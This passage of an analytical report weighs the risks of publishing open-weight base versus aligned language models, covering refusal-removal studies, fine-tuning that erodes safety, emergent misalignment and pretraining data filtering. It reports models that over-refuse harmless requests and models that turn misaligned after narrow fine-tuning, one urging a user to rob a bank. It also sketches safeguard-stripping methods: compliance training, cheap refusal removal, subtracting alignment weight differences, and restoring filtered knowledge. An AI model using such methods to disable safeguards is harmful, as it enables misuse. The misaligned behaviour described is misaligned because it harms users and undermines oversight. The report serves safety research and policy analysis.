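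The claim that base models are poor at long tasks is harder to check, because DeepSeek published no results for the base model on such tasks. It tested only the aligned version on programming with a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps. The base model may have some of this skill, since DeepSeek added examples of agentic work late in pretraining. Most of the skill probably comes from post-training, because DeepSeek trained one of its specialist models for agentic tasks at that stage.

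The base model could be the better tool in some ways. Base models repeat more of their training text word for word, which might help someone who needs one exact passage. Their answers also vary more, which might help someone who plans to try the same thing a hundred times. The advantage of variety may be small, however, since the base and aligned models did about equally well with 16 attempts in Karouzos and colleagues' maths test.

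### Prompting a base model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, found that prompting alone could lead base models to give harmful answers about as good as those of maliciously fine-tuned models. This challenges some people's assumption that a base model's poor grasp of instructions is a safeguard.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the largest model in the study was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. GPT-4 graded the answers for qualities such as relevance and detail, so the grades do not establish that the instructions would work. The study covered only written answers. It supports the claim that a base model can pass on harmful knowledge, but it does not show whether one can carry out a long task. Newer base models may be easier to prompt because their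 training data contains far more chatbot transcripts, though that is a guess.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers went much further with an aligned model, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They started from a nearly finished aligned version and never released the models they made from it.

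A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests cut refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. Separate versions were also trained for biology and cybersecurity, with the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while working on expert questions. Some of these involved finding mistakes that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. The researchers compared the trained model with a version of o3 that does not refuse and with three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

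| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how, multiple choice) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Free-response questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems in unpublished protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |
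| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, so a model could not look up the answers. The fine-tuned model scored above the experts' score of about 20% on the free-response questions, but below the 54% that marks a strong expert on ProtocolQA.

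The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser. The published model scored zero on the free-response questions only because it refused to answer them. So the attackers mostly got the model to share what it already knew and helped it look up the rest.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers gave gpt-oss a command line, a browser and 264 practice challenges, many from student hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

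The attackers had little hidden ability to unlock, since the original gpt-oss never refused these challenges. Most of its failures also came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agentic tasks, and the researchers were not surprised that extra practice at hacking added little. An attacker who started from the base model would have had to do all of that earlier training too.

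They also asked whether an attacker could succeed by trying again and again. They fitted this formula to the model's results:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges the model solves within $k$ attempts, and $p$ is its chance of success on one attempt. The exponent $\alpha$ accounts for repeated attempts that fail in similar ways. On this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could manage that when privately searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

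OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either field. The comparison with open rivals probably overstated the dangers of gpt-oss, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model. But they had simple tools and fairly little training data, so a real attacker might get further.

The researchers did not attack the base model, which made sense because OpenAI was not going to publish it. Their results therefore cannot show whether publishing the base model as well would have added any risk.

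### Inkling without its refusals

Thinking Machines ran a more limited study. It fine-tuned variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants gave no new help in these areas and were comparable to existing open models.

The company describes training the models to comply, but not training them for biology or hacking, which OpenAI did. Its study therefore shows roughly what a casual attacker gets by removing refusals, but is weaker evidence about a well-funded attacker who also trains the model in new skills. The company did not publish scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the variants came to the best open models. It gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested the dangerous capabilities, and none of the four found any that would meaningfully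 increase real-world risk beyond what open models already made possible.

Thinking Machines reported that removing Inkling's refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability", as one would expect if refusals affect little besides willingness. But this finding covers two aligned models and, as with gpt-oss, nobody reported the same test on their base models.

### Aligned versions with weak safeguards

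An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or from carrying out offensive operations. The two agencies switched off system-level safeguards on the American closed models so that refusals would not hide their capabilities, but they report no such step for Kimi K3.

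One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

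The network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, and the institutes deliberately built a route through it and gave the model its first foothold. Still, a year earlier gpt-oss had failed every simulated attack OpenAI set it when it was given no hints, even after special training. The two sets of networks differ, so this is only a rough sign of progress. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a more systematic estimate from AISI, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence about open models released since.

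CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2. Its safeguards likewise allowed help with writing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison, but it appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. The behaviour of "aligned" models therefore varies widely, as scores from Thinking Machines Lab also suggest.

| Model (scores in %) | Plainly harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Adversarial requests (FORTRESS) | Harmless requests (FORTRESS) |
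|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98.6 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 98.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |

Higher scores are better in every column. All five models handled plainly harmful requests almost perfectly but differed on requests designed to get past refusals. Claude Fable 5 was the safest on those but did badly on harmless requests, presumably because it refused many of them. Thinking Machines Lab chose which tests and models to include, so the ranking of its own model deserves some caution.

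Of the five models, Kimi K2.5 scored best on StrongREJECT, which tests plain requests, but second worst on adversarial requests. An attacker could therefore try rewording a request before paying to remove the model's refusals. In the independent evaluation that Nexairi Mentis describes, removing them cost an expert less than $500.

Withholding a base model does little to prevent hacking if the published aligned version already helps with it. Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without modification, and gpt-oss did the same for hacking competition challenges. But gpt-oss refused the free-response questions on biological threats until the researchers retrained it.

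### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares what a tester can get from a current base model and from its aligned version, given the same time and money for each. Hossain and colleagues attacked both base and aligned models, but most of their models were small, and they graded written answers instead of completed tasks.

Let $A(e)$ be the highest dangerous-capability score that someone can reach with effort $e$ when starting from the aligned version, and let $B(e)$ be the highest score from the base. If the aligned version is already public, publishing the base adds

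$$\max\bigl(0,\; B(e) - A(e)\bigr)$$

For an attacker with little time or money, releasing the base model probably adds nothing on long tasks, because the base needs a lot of training before it can use tools well. With more effort, the scores of the base and aligned versions should move closer together. The base could even score higher if post-training had damaged a useful ability, or if the developer had found a way to make the aligned version resist retraining.

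There is more reason to expect the aligned version to be more dangerous in hacking than in biology, because hacking depends heavily on skill with tools. Biology depends more on knowledge, and the two versions have about the same knowledge. Even in biology, gpt-oss benefited from a web browser, which OpenAI had trained it to use before the researchers began their attack.

DeepSeek V4 would suit such an experiment, because both versions are public in two sizes and a tester could begin with the smaller one. The tester would need to use the same data and tools for each version, count expert hours as well as computing costs, and repeat the comparison at several budgets, since a base model that looks harmless after $500 of training might not after $500,000.

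## What developers inherit when they build on each version

Suppose a small clinic wants an assistant that answers patients' questions by text message, such as when to stop eating before a blood test. The clinic has 5,000 past questions with its nurses' answers, which it can use to train either the base or the aligned version of an open model. Patients will also send messages that the nurses' answers barely cover, such as "I don't think I can do this any more" or a question about how much of a medicine would be fatal.

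### Starting from the base

Without further training, a base model might continue the second message with another sad sentence or a reply from an invented stranger. Training on the nurses' answers would teach it to reply as the clinic does. But if only ten of the 5,000 messages came from people in crisis, the model would have very few examples of the replies that matter most. It may also respond badly to "explain that more simply" if patients rarely asked the nurses for that.

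The clinic therefore has to find general instruction data and write its own examples of refusals and crisis replies. A good crisis reply shows concern, gives an emergency number and tells the patient how to reach a person, so a stock refusal isn't enough. In return, the clinic sets the assistant's limits, and could let it discuss overdose symptoms with a worried parent.

Most clinics would probably start from the aligned version anyway, because it saves work and may give better results. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a model for scientific work, compared the two starting points and found the instruction-tuned one slightly better overall. The two performed about equally in some areas, and the instruction-tuned model did better where post-training adds a lot of ability. The comparison did not cover safety.

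### How ordinary training weakens refusals

The aligned version can already answer questions, and if its developer did the safety tuning well, it will refuse to state a fatal dose and will point a person in crisis towards help. The clinic's training could damage these behaviours without anyone noticing. The training examples contain nothing harmful, but nearly all of them teach the model to answer at once.

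In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can make an aligned model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst grade.

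In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the Alpaca experiment but counted refusals. They also trained models to summarise dialogues, a narrower task that is more like the clinic's. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) is closer still because it compares two Qwen3 models with derivatives that others had trained for medicine. In its Japanese conversations, a user presses for unsafe medical help over three turns. A higher score means a safer model.

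| Study | Aligned model | Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | Worst harm grade | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | Worst harm grade | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | Worst harm grade | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | Refusals | 97.0% | 13.3% |
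| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | Refusals | 97.0% | 90.3% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogue summaries | Refusals | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-8B | Medical | Safety score | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-32B | Medical | Safety score | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The two Alpaca results for Llama 2 look very different partly because Hsu and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, even if it was useless or harmless. The average harm grade in their test was only 2.25 out of 5. They also trained at a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues, and for five passes through the data instead of one.

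These settings matter a great deal. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. Hsu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama 3's failure rate by only about three points when the learning rate was suitable. *DataRx* (2026) argues that earlier studies may have underestimated the problem by choosing unusually safe models and cautious learning rates, so this small increase may not mean that newer models are less vulnerable. The clinic can't tell from these numbers how its own model will behave.

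Medical training does not always make a model less safe, either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety fell in three families of medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but rose consistently in a fourth, UltraMedical. Developers can evidently add medical skill without making a model less safe, though this seems to take deliberate effort.

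One explanation is that refusals depend mostly on a reply's opening words, and training on thousands of examples that open with an answer makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless training disrupts a refusal mechanism on the output side of the network. If so, the clinic's training can easily break refusals, but they should also be easy to repair.

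A careless developer might still end up with a safer model by starting from an aligned version, even one weakened by fine-tuning, than from a base with no safety training, but the evidence doesn't guarantee it. After Alpaca training, Llama 2 refused 13% of harmful requests, while Du and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama 3.1 base refused 21%. The models and requests were different, so the comparison is only a reason not to assume that inherited refusals survive.

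### When bad behaviour spreads

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* in 2025, after they trained aligned models to write code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved badly in response to general prompts, most strongly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not cause this, nor did training on insecure code presented as teaching material.

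A clinic that trains an assistant on its old answers may include some that are wrong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, while correct advice on the same subjects caused none.

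A few mistakes by the nurses probably wouldn't have this effect. The OpenAI researchers used thousands of wrong answers, and when they mixed in right answers, the damage depended on the share that were wrong. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. They also found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

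The clinic also can't rely on a refusal test to catch the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it still refused 98.1% of plainly harmful requests, down from 99.0%. But its accuracy on a test of deception fell from 51.4% to 26.9%.

### Training both versions on the same data

Schreiber and Goldstein also compared base and aligned versions of open models by training both on the same data. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, which a base model can complete as naturally as an assistant can. One was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 added "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun.

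Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers then subtracted the average after insecure code from the average after secure code:

$$\Delta = \text{score}_{\text{secure}} - \text{score}_{\text{insecure}}$$

A larger $\Delta$ means the insecure code did more damage beyond that done by ordinary coding practice. In a second experiment, they used reckless medical advice and looked for the last point in training before the model became worse by a statistically significant amount. The table gives that point as a share of the total improvement in training loss, so a low figure means the model got worse early in training. For the code results, the table lists two training runs, with brackets around differences that were not statistically significant.

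| Model | Insecure code, base | Insecure code, aligned | Bad medical advice, base | Bad medical advice, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | (1.34), 2.29 | 3.06, 4.42 | No safe point | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | (0.34), 1.00 | (0.29), (0.24) | 4.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | (0.07), one run only | (0.22), (0.18) | 30.9% | 19.5% |

Neither base nor aligned models are reliably more resistant to damage when developers build on them. On code, the aligned DeepSeek suffered about twice as much damage as its base, but for Qwen only the base showed a significant effect, and only once. On medical advice, the DeepSeek and Qwen bases went wrong earlier than their aligned versions, while the aligned Llama went wrong earlier than its base.

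These results don't support a stronger conclusion, because the judge model agreed only moderately with a second judge and $\Delta$ measures extra damage rather than which version ended up safer. A model that starts out well behaved has more good behavior to lose. The data were also deliberately bad, whereas a clinic would train on mostly good answers. Training both versions on the same harmless data, with and without safety examples, would answer the policy question much better.

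Wang and colleagues made a related comparison using versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. These are not base models, but they help separate the effects of refusal training from those of the rest of post-training. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on examples of bad advice, the versions with and without refusal training became misaligned to a similar degree. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad answers, the version without refusal training became substantially more misaligned. Refusal training may therefore protect a model in some kinds of fine-tuning and make little difference in others.

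Some of the vulnerability seems to come from pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the internal states of either the pretrained or the aligned model could help predict which prompts would get bad answers after narrow training. But changing the pretraining data may not help much. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI all became misaligned after training on harmful advice, including one whose pretraining had made it better behaved at first.

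### Undoing the damage

The easiest remedy is to stop training sooner. In five of the seven runs where insecure code had caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein avoided it by choosing an earlier checkpoint, and the model kept at least 90% of the coding skill. This never worked as well for bad medical advice, because the skill and the harm emerge too close together in training. A clinic should therefore correct its data before deciding when to stop training.

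More training can help too. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in conditions that resemble its earlier training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Adding instructions like those in the insecure-code data brought substantial misalignment back on two of eight questions.

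### Repair with both sets of weights

Publishing the base and aligned versions together makes another repair possible. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives the change that post-training made, and a developer can use it to decide which parts of a later fine-tuning run to keep. Safe LoRA takes its name from LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small add-on. For each layer, it starts from the difference

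$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

and builds a matrix that projects onto it:

$$\hat{C} = V (V^{\top} V)^{-1} V^{\top}$$

The method compares $\Delta W$, the change from the clinic's training, with $\hat{C}\,\Delta W$, the part of that change that lies along the alignment difference. It replaces $\Delta W$ with $\hat{C}\,\Delta W$ where the two are very dissimilar and leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged elsewhere.

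Imagine a layer with only two numbers. Post-training changed them by $(3, 4)$, and the clinic's training changed them by $(2, -1)$. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives $3 \times 2 + 4 \times (-1) = 2$. The squared length of the alignment difference is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, so the projection is

$$\frac{2}{25}\,(3, 4) = (0.24,\ 0.32)$$

The original and projected changes have a similarity of about 0.18, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In one experiment on Llama 2, Hsu and colleagues replaced any change that scored below 0.35 with its projection, and the same rule would replace this one. The clinic would then lose most of what the layer had learned, because the projected change is less than a fifth as long as the original.

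They also offer a faster version that divides by the length of the difference instead of its square. In the example it gives $(1.2, 1.6)$, which points the same way as the exact projection but is five times as long, so it isn't a true projection. In real layers, $V$ is a large matrix. If it is square and has full rank, the exact formula gives the identity matrix, and projecting the clinic's change leaves it untouched. The faster version still has an effect because it gives more weight to directions that post-training changed strongly. Hsu and colleagues report good results from both versions, so perhaps their matrices had lower rank, or rounding affected the exact calculation.

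Alpaca training cut Llama 2's refusals to 13.3%. Safe LoRA brought them back to 93.3%, and the model's score for general usefulness rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. The researchers also mixed 100 harmful examples into the dialogue-summary data, which cut refusals to 54.5%. Safe LoRA raised them to 91.2% and lowered summary quality by less than one point. It had to change only about 11% of the layers.

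The gains on Llama 3 were smaller. With the same harmful examples in the summary data, refusals rose from 79.4% to 89.7%, and the method had to change about 35% of the layers. With harmless summaries alone, there was almost no loss of safety to repair. The method barely increased refusals and lowered summary quality by 1.4 points.

The alignment difference includes everything that post-training changed, such as tone and skill at following instructions, so it is only a rough guide to safety. It is also no better than the safety tuning that produced it. *SafeMERGE* (2025) found that an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model was not sufficient for Qwen-2, and its researchers trained the model further on 500 safety examples.

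Later methods try to preserve more of the new training. *CSULoRA* (2026) uses the same difference between aligned and base weights, but weakens the parts of an update outside the aligned directions that a strict projection might discard. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) works during training and doesn't need the base model. It finds the internal directions associated with refusal in the aligned model and penalizes training that moves the model along them. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that harmful requests succeeded about as rarely against the fine-tuned models as against the original aligned versions, and that the fine-tuned models remained competitive at their new tasks.

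Safe LoRA also works without a published base. Hsu and colleagues made a stand-in by training the aligned version on harmful examples until it lost its safeguards, and the repair worked almost exactly as well as with Meta's base. A clinic using gpt-oss could do the same. Publishing the base saves honest developers some work and the need to make a harmful model, but they could do the repair without it.

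A clinic that fine-tuned the base model might be able to give its finished model the developer's alignment by adding the full difference between the aligned and base models' weights. Someone could also subtract that difference from a model built on the aligned version to weaken its refusals.

### What to publish with a base

A developer that publishes a base model can make it easier for others to build a safe model on it by publishing its safety data too. Qi and colleagues cite work by Bianchi and colleagues, who made the original Llama, a model with no safety tuning, safer by mixing safety examples into the Alpaca training data. The same kind of data partly protects an aligned model. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the share of GPT-3.5's replies with the worst harm grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca. When they added 500 safety examples to that training, the share was 19.7%,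 and 1,000 examples did no better.

The quality of the examples matters as well as the number. Refusals alone might teach the assistant not to give a fatal dose, but the person writing at two in the morning needs a reply that leads them to help. The clinic also needs tests for its own setting. Qi and colleagues found that safety fell unevenly, with fraud and malware among the weaker categories, so a general score could look fine even if crisis replies had got worse.

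The clinic could learn how to use such data from training code and recipes, such as those Ai2 publishes with its OLMo models. A small clinic may not be able to follow them, though, so a ready-made aligned version is still more useful to most beginners.

Separate filters need less expertise. One can check a patient's message before it reaches the assistant, and another can check the reply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes such tools as very valuable to release with open weights but trivial for users to disable. Being easy to disable is a serious weakness against an attacker who runs the model on his own machine, but it matters much less for the clinic, which controls the service and wants the filter to work. A filter also keeps working if fine-tuning damages the assistant's refusals, although it may miss a message that only hints at a crisis.

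Developers could also publish a safety add-on. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), researchers trained such add-ons on base versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama and attached them to the aligned versions without more training. These add-ons resisted most attacks about as well as add-ons trained directly on the aligned versions, though they did worse against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They also often reduced the model's ability less. A single add-on might therefore serve many derivatives of one base, but the researchers tested only each developer's own aligned version.

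### How many derivatives start from each version

The aligned version, which the clinic would probably choose, seems to be the more common choice, though nobody has published a reliable count. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traced the ancestry of 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and found that the aligned version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had more connections than any other. The Hugging Face sample in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) included 28 derivatives of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 17 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only 7 of Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The researchers chose these models to test methods of predicting performance or tracing ancestry, so the samples may not represent what people build.

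Counting derivatives properly requires first defining the term. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) includes compressed and merged copies as well as models with further training. People make many compressed copies of a popular aligned version, but these copies don't show that anyone chose it as a starting point for a new product. Model cards are also confusing because they often list a model's parent under "base model" even when the parent is an aligned version.

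Counting only direct parents also understates the influence of base models, since the whole Qwen2.5-7B family descends from one base. But if the samples are roughly accurate about direct parents, more developers risk damaging safety tuning they inherited than have to build it from scratch, and withholding base models would not reduce that risk.

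## Whether dangerous knowledge can be left out of a base model

The base and aligned versions of a model share the same pretraining, so any knowledge the developer leaves out at that stage is missing from both. If someone removes the refusals from such a model, it will respond to dangerous requests but lack the information to answer them. So far, filtering the pretraining data works fairly well for biology in small models. It looks much harder for hacking, and people can put the missing knowledge back.

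### How filtering works

To filter training data, a developer first has experts collect documents on the dangerous subject and harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. Software then searches the whole training collection for terms typical of the dangerous documents. This takes little compute but is crude, since a list that includes "pathogens" may also match a poster about covering your cough. A classifier, a small model trained on the experts' examples, therefore estimates how likely each matched document is to be dangerous. The developer deletes those that score above a chosen threshold, replaces them with other text and pretrains the model from scratch.

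A filter can miss dangerous documents or delete useful ones, and researchers measure these errors with two ratios:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents deleted}}{\text{all dangerous documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents deleted}}{\text{all documents deleted}}$$

Raising the threshold for removing documents keeps more useful ones but also lets more dangerous ones through. In a hypothetical collection of one million documents, 1,000 are dangerous.

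| Filter | Deleted | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, lost | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term search alone | 80,000 | 20 | 79,020 | 98% | 1.2% |
| With classifier, low threshold | 40,000 | 50 | 39,050 | 95% | 2.4% |
| With classifier, high threshold | 9,000 | 300 | 8,300 | 70% | 7.8% |

The filter in the last row wrongly deletes fewer than 1% of harmless documents, but dangerous documents are so rare that harmless ones still make up 92% of what it deletes.

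The 79,000 web pages lost out of a million would mostly be about medicine and biology, whereas losing that many random pages would hardly matter. It is also unclear how many missed documents are too many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models need stricter filtering because they can learn more from each document.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

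The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, a small fraction of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.

The researchers tried to remove knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions, tests for this knowledge. To build the filter, they had Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms from papers on the subject, and kept 6,178 terms that were much less common in other biology papers. A search flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of some 410 million pretraining documents.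 They also trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

On labelled test documents, the term search had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. More than a third of those documents were on the target subject, so precision on ordinary web pages was probably far lower. The search terms include "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", and the search would have flagged a health page that used both.

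The "strong" filter deleted everything the search caught. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text, it kept documents that the classifier approved.

| Test (scores in %) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all four answers shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
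| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored close to 25% on the second test, which is what guessing would score, so they knew almost nothing about the material. Their higher scores on the first test may partly reflect test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, and the researchers had already dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

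General ability barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so that average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

These averages could hide a loss of legitimate biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology separately with school and college questions and found only minor effects. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge the filters are meant to remove, but people working in those fields would probably lose the most. They acknowledge that their filters delete a lot of useful text and expect better classifiers to reduce the loss.

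The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training each one for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers about the target subject. The models improved somewhat but still performed well below the unfiltered model, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Developers' own tests of such defences have often proved too optimistic, but anyone can download these models and try a stronger attack.

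Training on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, so the clinic that accidentally weakens its assistant's refusals would be unlikely to restore knowledge of dangerous biology the same way.

### Putting the knowledge back

An attack of 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands, so they expect finding good training material to be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. But nobody has measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

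An attacker may not have to train the model. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well because they could use information in the prompt that they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous subjects, prevented them from using the abstracts this way. But no model withstood an attack that combined further training with abstracts in the prompt.

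This weakness helps legitimate users, since a vaccine laboratory could supply the papers its model lacks. A company that hosts a model could reserve a library of such papers for trusted customers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but nobody can impose that limit on a downloaded model.

In 2025 the researchers argued that anyone who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. In autumn 2026 the lead author, O'Brien, wrote that he had focused too much on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to code, yet he now gets a great deal of help from AI agents that automate his experiments. By the same reasoning, a novice with a stack of technical papers might gain a lot from a model that can explain them and plan the work.

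O'Brien now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that his paper was "too rosy". He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He wants developers to find ways to stop an open model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt, but he thinks the science needed to do this is missing.

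One skilled person could also restore the knowledge and publish a modified copy, so filtering may buy a useful delay but not lasting protection.

### Anthropic's study

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained pairs of models with and without it. On WMDP questions, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they measured how much of the advantage over guessing had gone:

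$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The same formula gives a 42% reduction for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* when the model sees all four answers, and a complete reduction when it doesn't. The studies used different filters and questions, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove.

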